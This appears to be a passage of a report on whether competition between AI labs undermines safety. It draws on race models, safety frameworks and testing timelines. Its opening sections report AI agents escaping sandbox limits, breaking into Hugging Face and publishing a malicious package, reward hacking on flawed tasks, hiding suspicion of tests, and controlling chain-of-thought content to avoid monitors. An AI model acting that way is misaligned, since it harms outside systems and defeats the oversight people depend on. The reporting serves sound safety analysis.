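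There are signs that such training helps. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Cyber scored 99.93% on staying within scope.

That leaves about seven failures in 10,000 attempts. At the same rate, a run of 20,000 agents would produce about 14 failures, and at Hugging Face a single agent had set up the main message board. The rate might be higher or lower on a different task.

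Anthropic's models have improved too, from a worse starting point. Four Claude models got into real systems during security tests that should have had no internet access, because someone had left the connection open. In the case that most worries Anthropic, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. When Anthropic recreated such a situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic found some evidence that extra training in good behaviour explains part of the improvement.

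These results are also hard to interpret because models can often recognize a test. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing this down, which researchers discovered only by examining the model's internal activity. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test might behave worse in real use. Tests can also overstate how badly a model would behave in real use, since Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

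METR was partly reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse misbehavior. It would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, in case that model had learned to avoid detection. Astra raises this concern because OpenAI says it is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. Half as many flags could mean that Astra misbehaves half as often, or that the monitors miss more. The first explanation is more likely, because OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which staff told it to try. But the improvement has not been steady enough to rely on, and within weeks OpenAI shelved the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

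### Is competition to blame?

Anthropic's documents show that it trained models on flawed tasks and was making tasks faster than it could check them. Whether competition set this pace, and whether slower work would have produced fewer flaws, is not established. Both are reasonable guesses, since Anthropic depends on new models for its revenue and each generation needs harder tasks.

The evidence from OpenAI is more ambiguous. In late May, staff noticed an agent using the message board and getting disallowed internet access. On 5 July the company opened a security incident after the agents' activity caused an outage, yet it was running ExploitGym again by 8 July. OpenAI says the people who handled the July incident did not know about the message board. The restart looks hasty, but poor communication could have led to the same decision at a company with no rivals.

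Flawed tasks are also common where there is less reason to hurry. At least 16% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified had faulty tests, more than the "over 10%" that Anthropic flagged in its own training, though the figures are only roughly comparable because Anthropic counted several kinds of fault. Reward hacking also predates the current competition. OpenAI cites a decade-old example in which a program playing a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the course.

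Better models may also be part of the problem. A weak model that faces the wrong answer in the temperature task will probably fail, while a stronger one may find the file with the check. The same tasks can therefore become more dangerous from one generation of models to the next, even if nobody adds new flaws. A company without competitors would face this too, but it could take as long as it liked to recheck its old tasks before training the next model. Competition did not prevent Anthropic from stopping for about a month in April to repair its environments, but by then it had already trained Mythos Preview on some of the flawed ones.

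## What do formal models of an AI race predict?

Economists and game theorists build simplified models of a race, in which they can add or remove a rival and work out what a self-interested company would do. They can't do this with real companies, so nobody can observe whether Anthropic would have checked its training tasks more carefully in 2026 without competition. The models' results depend heavily on who suffers when something goes wrong. In most of them, a catastrophe ruins the companies too, which gives them a reason to be careful. Companies may lack that reason when criminals use a coding model to attack someone else.

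### Two companies decide whether to release

Suppose two companies, A and B, have each trained a model that is good at breaking into computers, and each must decide whether to hold it back or release it. This table uses invented numbers to show how good each outcome is for each company, with A's number first.

| | B holds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **A releases** | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

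If B holds, A gets 6 by releasing and 5 by holding. If B releases, A gets 2 by releasing and 0 by holding. Releasing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both release and get 2, although each would have got 5 if both had held. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and companies can end up in one even when they understand the danger.

Now suppose that each company that releases has to pay 1.5 for the harm its model does, perhaps through lawsuits. A company that releases alone then gets 4.5, which is less than the 5 it gets if both hold. But if B releases, A still does better by releasing too, because it gets 0.5 instead of 0. There are now two stable outcomes, one in which both hold and one in which both release, and each company's better choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If A believes that B will hold with probability *p*, holding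 is worth 5*p* to A on average, and releasing is worth 4.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*). Holding is better if *p* is more than one half.

If the charge is 3, a company that releases alone gets only 3, and if both release, each gets −1. Each company therefore does better by holding, whatever its rival does. With these payoffs, a charge below 1 leaves the dilemma in place. Between 1 and 2, the outcome depends on whether each company trusts the other to hold. Above 2, holding is the better choice even without that trust.

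### A race with one winner

Real companies choose how careful to be, as well as whether to hold or release. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

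A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, even its own, and all *n* teams have chosen the same safety level, *s*. If one team lowers its level by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win, so its expected gain is *se*ε/μ. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case lowering safety only adds danger, an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, the teams choose complete safety.

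The next table applies the paper's formulas to μ = 2 and shows the probability of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them make a disaster more likely. More surprisingly, so does more information about teams' capabilities. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team knows exactly how much safety it can maintain without losing the race, which is its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and the maximum enmity of 1, it sets its safety at 0.3 and accepts a 70% risk of disaster.

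However, adding teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Public information can also be safer than private information when both enmity and the importance of skill are low.

Companies that sell coding models know a lot about each other's abilities from benchmarks and product launches, and their leads are short. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, both conditions make a race more dangerous. But the model assumes a single winner, which fits these companies badly because the lead changes so often that a company in second place this month can expect another chance soon. The model also has each team choose its safety level only once, so no team can respond later to what a rival does.

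### The prize and the shared danger

AI companies can race quickly even if finishing first brings little advantage. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that divide their computing power among research on more capable models, safety research and customers. The race starts with a model that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that outdoes human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any of the companies destroys what all three have at stake. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares companies that choose their own pace with companies under a common rule that sets the same research share for all three to maximise their joint value.

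| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Length of the race | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No commercial prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The racing companies are so much faster for two reasons. Arriving earlier improves a company's odds of winning the commercial prize, and each company counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, because the other two bear the rest.

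Gan measures both forces by calculating how much safer a month's delay must make the race before a company accepts it. He expresses safety as cumulative hazard, the monthly rate of danger added up over the whole race. Under the common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for receiving the money later. A racing company requires a reduction of 8.3 points, of which 0.25 make up for the later money, 0.5 come from ignoring the danger to the others, and 7.5 come from the contest.

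In Gan's main case, arriving first improves a company's chance of winning the prize but does not guarantee it. A head start of one year multiplies the company's odds against a rival by 2.5. By the same formula, a lead of seven weeks, the median that Epoch AI found, would raise its chance of the prize only from 33% to about 36%. Yet this small advantage is enough to keep half of all computing power in capability research, because the prize makes up half of what the industry stands to gain.

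One company holding back alone does little good. If one of the three cuts its research to the 0.06% of the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction that the common rule would bring. Requiring more safety research also has a limited effect. When Gan raises every company's safety share from 5% to 25%, the racing companies put 75% of their computing power into capability research, and the risk falls only to 54%. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety audits, to leave the pace unchanged.

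Gan also finds that open source would slow the race to the coordinated pace. In his model, open source means that every company publishes its research findings immediately, so all of them work from one shared frontier. No company can get ahead, and each company's work changes the timing and danger for all of them together, so none has a reason to go faster than the group would choose. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, so some of the competition would remain. Foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, could also use the published findings.

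The striking numbers in the table depend on assumptions. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. He also assumes that racing companies spend half of their computing power on capability research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that share. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for companies to race this way, not whether they do.

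If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule still lowers the risk to about 4%, but the contest accounts for only 44% of the difference, compared with 65% in the main case. The 44% and 65% are averages over the order in which Gan removes the two forces. If the probability at full speed is below about 12%, the model no longer reproduces the assumed race, because companies would put more than half of their computing power into research even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gives a probability of 5% to 10%, but he argues that it should be higher in a world where AI takes off this quickly.

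The model also leaves customer revenue out of the companies' payoffs, which include only the value at the end of the race. But coding agents already bring in billions of dollars that pay for the next AI model. Adding this revenue might slow the race by giving companies a reason to use their chips for customers instead of research. It might also speed up the race, since Anthropic tells investors that new AI models drive usage.

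### When can rivals hold back together?

In Gan's model, companies pick one speed and keep to it, but real companies can watch a rival and react. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research raises the level of capability that is safe at a steady rate, but more slowly than a company at full speed raises its model's capability. Once the leading model is above that level, a disaster can strike at any time and end both companies' profits. A company's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

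Suppose a year at full speed multiplies a company's profit by 7.4 if its rival stands still and by 2.7 if the rival races too, while safety advances at half of full speed. These rates come from one of the paper's examples, with a year as the unit of time. Suppose also that the danger is the same however far the leading model is above the safe level. The result then depends on how likely a disaster is during a year above that level.

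If the probability is below 39%, the two companies cannot sustain pacing, where both advance only as fast as safety does, because either would earn more by racing. Between 39% and 63%, both racing and pacing are stable, as in the release game with a charge of 1.5. Above 63%, pacing is still stable but permanent racing is not, because the leader gains from slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

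A greater danger makes the companies safer because they hold back only when they have enough to lose. Faster safety research also helps, because a company that keeps pace with it gives up less growth. If safety advanced at 90% of full speed, the two boundaries would fall from 39% and 63% to about 10% and 18%.

In the middle range, both companies may prefer pacing but be unable to reach it on their own. In one case that Fudenberg and Koh work through, the leader slows down while its rival keeps racing, and ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced. A company that cares only about profit would refuse even this small loss, but one whose managers also care about the public might accept it. The model leaves out such motives, though Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if companies considered losses to society.

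A company that is ahead would also find pacing hard to justify to investors who bought shares because of its lead. In the strategy that Fudenberg and Koh study, the company behind works at full speed until it catches up, while the leader may pause and wait for it.

Pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their capabilities. If rivals see a new model only when its maker deploys it, a company can race in secret during the delay before deployment and build a lead before anyone responds. Below the lower boundary, pacing fails whatever the delay, and above the upper one it survives any delay. Between the two, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough.

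With the growth rates above and the steep discounting of future profits in the paper's example, the formula allows a delay of about seven months if the yearly probability of disaster is 59%, but only about one month if it is 45%. Anthropic was already training Mythos Preview in February 2026 and announced it in April, a delay of roughly two months. The example is too artificial to show whether two months is too long for real companies, but it does show that a modest change in the probability of disaster can greatly change the allowed delay.

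Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside each company could shorten the delay by reporting on internal models. In their earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a company that stops can't start again, but the results also depend on monitoring. When monitoring is no better than a certain threshold, there is a stable outcome in which both companies race until disaster is certain. Monitoring above that threshold eliminates this outcome.

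This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because companies can do different things with the information in each model. In the older model, a company can only see how close its rival is and cut its own safety to match. If it can also respond over time, a rival that secretly speeds up risks setting off a race, which may deter it. Publishing benchmark scores may therefore do harm by revealing who is ahead. Showing a rival what is in training may do good, but only if the companies have an agreement, because the rival can then check whether it has been broken.

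### An experiment with people

All these models assume players who calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They paired participants recruited online and had each play a company developing a technology. The analysis covers 338 people.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Unsafe moved a player forward one and a half steps instead of one, and earned them more that round. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each extra round had a 20% chance of ending it. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two shared them if they were level. But a winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this grew with the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending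 on the group.

The prize made even a little risk-taking attractive. In a nine-round game in the 90% group, if both players always choose Safe, each earns 59 points, including half of the prize. If one player instead chooses Unsafe just once, that player has a 10% chance of losing it all but otherwise wins the whole prize, averaging about 99 points. If both choose Unsafe every time, each averages only about 7.

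The data did not support the main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had written down in advance. People in the 90% group did not play Unsafe significantly less often than people in the 60% group, and a separate test of attitude to risk did not predict people's choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that people were more likely to play Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In the fullest version of the analysis, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after an opponent's Unsafe move, for a player who was level with the opponent and had played Safe in the previous round.

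The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, the one who was ahead was less likely to choose Unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The effect of being ahead was different after a player's own Unsafe move. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these patterns are associations, since each choice depends on everything that happened before it.

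The finding that participants copied their opponents is the better supported one, and it agrees with the models in which a company holds back only if its rival does. It is uncertain how far this applies to companies. Participants played a few rounds against an opponent they would never meet, whereas an AI company has lawyers, a board and a reputation that lasts for years. The game also could not harm anyone outside it, so the experiment does not test whether people would take the same risks if strangers could be hurt.

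### Could competition reward safety?

Companies in many industries compete without selling deadly products. The Berkman Klein Center's *Having our cake and eating it too*, the announcement of a talk by Amanda Askell, raises the question of why we don't see companies cut corners more often in other private markets if competitive pressure makes AI companies do so.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the usual answer. Customers who can tell that a product is unsafe will pay less for it or buy another one. A company that sells dangerous products loses its reputation and may face lawsuits or burdensome regulation. A company that expects to be in business for a long time therefore has selfish reasons to invest in safety. In the release game, these are the penalties that make releasing a bad choice.

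Being careful may also put a company at less of a disadvantage than the race models assume. Askell and colleagues point out that a company entering a market second can learn from the leader's research and knows more about customers and the rules, which could outweigh the benefit of coming first. They add that AI development may be a race without a finishing line, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead. The frequent changes of lead fit this description well, although companies in such a race still benefit from speed when the gaps are small.

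They name five conditions that help rivals cooperate, and each corresponds to a probability or payoff in the release game. It helps if companies trust each other (the probability *p*), gain a lot if all of them are careful (the 5 for holding together), lose little if they are careful alone (the 0), gain little by exploiting a careful rival (the 6), and suffer if nobody is careful (the 2).

Small changes in payoffs can greatly change what a company should do. In the version with a charge of 1.5, A holds only if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. If some customers stay loyal to a company that holds alone, so that it gets 0.4 instead of nothing, A should hold if it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that B will. A bank that signs a long contract with a careful company may therefore do more for safety than its share of the revenue suggests, because the contract makes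 holding back less risky for that company.

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, thought market incentives for safety looked weaker in AI than in other industries, partly because customers can hardly judge how safe such a complex system is. They did not conclude that the market would make AI safe.

But the formal models are biased, because they treat companies as if they cared only about winning or profit. Askell and colleagues call this assumption a worst case, because companies consist of people who mostly do not want to hurt anyone. They also warn that the assumption can be self-fulfilling. A manager who is sure that every rival will release has good reason to release too, as A does when *p* is low.

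### When outsiders bear the harm

Market incentives work best when an unsafe product hurts its buyer. If a coding agent deletes a customer's files or breaks into systems it was told to leave alone, the customer can see the damage, knows which company sold the agent, and can switch to a rival within days. Competition may well make agents less likely to cause this kind of damage, and it should also discourage reward hacking that customers notice.

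Misuse is different because customers have little reason to pay more for strict safeguards against it, especially ones that sometimes block their own work. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital, the hospital may never have been a customer of the company that made the model, and may not even find out that a model was involved. Some of the company's customers could be victims too, but buying from a more careful competitor would not protect them, since the criminal can still use the careless company's model.

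Askell and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a recall of Volkswagen cars whose brakes might fail. Faulty brakes endanger the driver, who has a reason to care, but also pedestrians, who had no say in the purchase. They also discuss facial recognition, where safeguards against misuse may cost a company more than they bring in unless the law holds it responsible for that misuse. Microsoft asked for regulation of its own industry for this reason.

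Suppose each release in the game does harm worth 3, but the company bears only a tenth of it through lawsuits and bad press. The company then loses 0.3 by releasing, and both companies release. A company would have to bear more than a third of the harm before it could be stable for both to hold, and more than two-thirds before holding was best whatever the rival did. Courts could impose such a penalty only if someone could trace an attack to a particular model. That is easier when the model runs on its maker's computers, where the maker can log requests, than when the attacker has downloaded it.

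The table assumes that the companies would be better off if both held back, which is plausible if the danger threatens them as well. But if the harm falls almost entirely on others and customers are eager for new coding models, each company might get 6 if both release and only 5 if both hold back. The companies would then face no dilemma, since both would prefer that they both release, but their interests would conflict with the public's.

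The same change weakens Gan's common rule, which he chooses to maximise what the companies have at stake, ignoring other people's losses. If only one catastrophe in ten ruined the companies and the other nine harmed outsiders, then by his formula a month's delay would have to lower cumulative hazard by 2.5 percentage points, instead of 0.25, before the companies jointly accepted it. In his main case, a threshold of about that size corresponds to a catastrophe probability of about 33%, compared with 6% under the original rule. A rule that protects outsiders would have to come from someone who counts their losses, such as a government.

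In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the companies might not hold back at all. With the growth rates used earlier, a 59% yearly probability of disaster is high enough to make pacing possible. But if only a tenth of that danger threatened the companies' own profits, the probability that mattered to them would be about 9%, far below the 39% that pacing requires. An attack with a coding model can still hurt the company that made it, for instance by prompting a government to restrict the company's products. But a company that expects to survive most attacks has much less reason to hold back than one that expects to be destroyed along with everyone else.

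Gan's result about open source depends on companies sharing the danger, so that each has the same reason to slow down as the group. If outsiders bear most of the danger, even the group has little reason to slow down. Publication would still remove the contest, which would slow the race somewhat, but it would also give attackers whatever the companies had learned. A criminal group with enough computing power could use a published method for training agents to build exploits just as well as a company could. Publication would also help volunteers who maintain widely used software, including those no company has chosen as a partner. Gan's model includes neither attackers nor defenders, so it cannot show which would gain more.

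## Do safety rules and testing give way when a rival moves first?

Some written safety rules have already given way. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training a model that it could not be sure was safe, and cited its competitors' behaviour as one reason. Since April 2025, OpenAI's rules have let it weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. The companies' conduct is harder to interpret. Reports of rushed testing at OpenAI go back to 2024, but in August 2026 the company disclosed that it had paused some of its most important training for two weeks, even though nothing obliged its rivals to do the same.

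### OpenAI's rule about rivals

The rule is part of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which also defines the High and Critical levels. It applies if another developer builds or releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its requirements in that area, but only if it has rigorously confirmed that this has happened and judges that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to show that they are.

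Some invented numbers show how much these conditions allow. Suppose the rival's model helps a criminal with an attack 30% of the time and OpenAI's model does so 5% of the time. If the two chances are independent, a criminal who tries both gets help 33.5% of the time (1 − 0.7 × 0.95). If OpenAI loosened its filters until its model helped 25% of the time, it would still be more protective than the rival, but the criminal's overall chance would rise to 47.5%. The condition on overall risk should forbid that. But if the rival's model has no working safeguards, the criminal gets help regardless of OpenAI's filters.

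OpenAI would therefore have the best case for relaxing its safeguards after someone releases an equally capable open-weight model, because users can remove that model's safeguards. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* cites Epoch AI's estimate that open models trail closed ones by about four months on average. If the gap is similar for cyber ability, OpenAI could have a case for relaxing a safeguard within months of introducing it.

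Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions without this rule. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards for a release are good enough, it takes into account the risk that other companies' models already pose. The rule's special conditions don't apply to that judgement. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases but may summarise or redact it, so outsiders might not find out that a rival's release had changed the decision.

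The day after OpenAI published the framework, Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the rule from critics including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on an online forum, complains instead that the standard for High models is "super vague" and leaves unclear how much assurance would be enough. This vagueness may matter more than the rule about rivals, because a company with a vague standard can lower its safeguards without needing an exception.

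OpenAI's first version of the framework, from December 2023, had firmer limits. The company graded each model's risk after applying safeguards, and could release the model only if the grade was "medium" or lower and continue developing it only if the grade was "high" or lower. The 2025 version replaced these grades with a judgement about whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The two versions may not differ much in practice, since both are based on the risk that remains after safeguards, but outsiders can check a grade more easily than a judgement.

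In August 2026, OpenAI said it would revise the framework again to cover training as well as release. By November it required safety cases (documented arguments that a model is safe enough) and a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to release. These requirements make OpenAI's process stricter but do not by themselves remove the rule about rivals.

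### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's safety framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, explains that the old policy defined levels of capability and the protections each level required to keep risk acceptable. Anthropic had committed to pausing development if it could not provide those protections. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic now publishes safety goals, along with reports that estimate the risk from its models.

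Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It argues that the danger from AI depends on every developer, and that the world could end up less safe if one of them paused while others carried on without strong protections. The policy therefore lists the protections Anthropic thinks each level of capability calls for separately from those it plans to adopt itself. Semafor quotes an executive's remark to TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". It also reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' help.

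Anthropic's argument is plausible if the other developers are less careful, because they would gain customers, staff and influence during a pause. But a company that pauses also stops adding to the danger itself. In Gan's model of three identical companies, one company holding back alone made a catastrophe less likely. Anthropic's claim requires the other companies to be so much less careful that the danger from their gains outweighs this benefit, and the policy's general argument does not show that they are.

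Versions 3.1 to 3.3 did not restore Anthropic's promise to pause. After readers questioned the wording of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. Version 3.2, from April, allows the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of the risk reports. Version 3.3, from May, revised the threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

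According to press reports from February, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A typical lead lasts about seven weeks, so Anthropic may rarely have a significant one.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, counts a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous among those that Anthropic abandoned, and asks to what extent the company broke its promises. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside Anthropic, thinks that making such specific commitments was a mistake and that aspirational goals work better. In fairness to Anthropic, the policy had always allowed for revision, including if other developers did not make similar commitments. But many people had understood the promise to be binding.

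Anthropic withdrew its promise because others might not hold back, but the withdrawal also gave them slightly less reason to do so. In the release game, a company holds back only if it thinks its rival probably will too. A binding promise gives the rival much more reason to expect this than a statement that the company "remains free" to pause.

### Can a careful company pull its rivals up?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says he thinks competition can also make companies more careful, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

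OpenAI's 2025 framework provides some independent evidence that companies copy each other's safety practices. In its footnotes, OpenAI says its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's policy, and that its criteria for choosing which dangers to track drew partly on Meta's framework. But writing a report is a far smaller burden than stopping a training run, so these examples don't show that rivals would copy a pause.

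Amodei acknowledges a tension in his strategy, since a leading company has more influence over others but also speeds up the whole field. He considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

Google DeepMind and Meta have also taken other developers into account. In its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind warned that its use of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta's framework of the same year based risk partly on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Under that test, a rival's release can lower the official risk of Meta's model even if the model hasn't changed, because it is no longer unique. In its August 2025 framework, xAI set a limit that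 doesn't depend on rivals. Its models had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. A fixed limit is harder to weaken, though the company can still choose the test or rewrite the limit.

### How long do companies test their models?

The best-known case of rushed testing is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI's safety staff had only nine days to test the model and worked 20-hour days, because executives wanted to launch before the conference. OpenAI told The Washington Post that it had not cut corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams. The Journal's account relies on unnamed sources, but it is stronger evidence than most because it links the launch date to a competitor's event.

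In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers had only days to examine OpenAI's newest models, compared with several months for GPT-4. The Decoder noted that OpenAI published its new framework, which includes a rule about rivals, shortly after reports of shorter safety reviews. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a short safety document, weeks later. In July, xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report.

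Shorter testing is not always worse, because companies now automate much of it. OpenAI says it relies on automated tests partly because it releases models more often, and it uses slower expert investigations to check them. A company that runs a thousand tests at once can finish in a day what once took weeks. But automation helps less when a model becomes too capable for the existing tests. AISI took five months to build the Zero Energy test. A company that wants to release a model within a month has to rely mostly on tests that already exist.

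OpenAI's dates for GPT-6 Astra give a rough idea of testing time in 2026. When OpenAI first warned on 7 August that the model might be Critical, it said that government agencies and AI safety organisations would test it. Outside testers who began then had at most 25 days before OpenAI announced its decision on 1 September, though some may have started earlier. That is far longer than the nine days reported for GPT-4o, but Astra was a much more dangerous model, and OpenAI had to prepare new safeguards in the same weeks.

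AISI's results for GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy appeared more than two months after customers began using the model. The results supported OpenAI's Critical rating, so they did not show that the company had underestimated the model. But a worse result would have come too late to affect the release.

Missed deadlines are hard to interpret too. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days past its three-month limit, and it extended the limit to six months. The company said the extra days had let its staff draw out more of the model's abilities and that the longer limit would prevent rushed tests. Both explanations are reasonable, but six months is a long time between tests when a company releases new models every few months. Anthropic also acknowledged that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for measuring a model's full ability, such as letting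 it make several attempts and keeping the best.

Outside testers' access has improved in at least one way. Anthropic now works with embedded evaluators, who are independent testers with access similar to employees'. They may be able to examine a model during training, which would make them less dependent on how much time a company leaves between finishing a model and selling it.

### What the pauses of 2026 cost

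The strongest evidence that AI companies sometimes slow down despite competition comes from the summer of 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored some of this work fairly quickly under tighter controls and reviewed the rest task by task. These measures were in addition to the two-week pause in reinforcement learning and the hold on its largest planned run.

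OpenAI says the new security measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Two weeks is more than a quarter of the typical lead, but the company continued smaller training runs during that time, so it did not lose two full weeks of progress. Monitoring also requires computing power permanently. OpenAI estimates that it takes roughly 20% as much as running the monitored models, or about one extra chip for every five running them.

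OpenAI paused again in September, after another agent in training got around internet restrictions. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, according to the Associated Press. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. In November, it acknowledged that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases".

Anthropic has paused some of its work too. In its August post on alignment and security, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A spokesperson later said it had delayed pre-training a recent model to allow time for better security. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, but he gives no figure in his essay.

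Delaying a launch can be expensive because customers soon move to newer models. Hürriyet Daily News reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. If a model sells for 26 weeks before its successor replaces it, launching it two weeks late without delaying the successor shortens its time on sale by about 8%. The loss would be larger if a rival used those two weeks to win customers who then stayed. Anthropic also warns investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" that have no such constraints.

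These pauses show that a company can stop valuable work while its rivals are close behind, but not that it would do so to protect outsiders. The agents had broken into OpenAI's own systems too, so the company was also protecting itself. It would gain much less directly from, say, spending two more weeks making a model harder for criminals to misuse against strangers.

The pauses were also narrower than OpenAI's rules might suggest. The 2025 framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards for that level. When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, it stopped only the work on Astra that failed to meet its new security controls. By 18 August, some of Astra's training and testing met those controls and could go ahead. OpenAI could reasonably argue that it had not yet confirmed the rating and that the new controls were the safeguards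 the framework required. But in 2025 it had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and it had not done so when it found that Astra might be Critical.

The rule about rivals does not explain this narrow interpretation. OpenAI's posts of 7 and 18 August describe stricter safeguards, not an exception because of a competitor. Vague terms allowed the company to continue some of its work without such an exception.

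### What employees told Axios

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November that many employees at both companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. The article draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said the models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

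Employees who knew what releasing these models could mean said they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Several also thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were. These employees were describing what they expected their employers to do. Both companies were still holding the models back at the time, and Mills does not report that either had released one against its researchers' advice.

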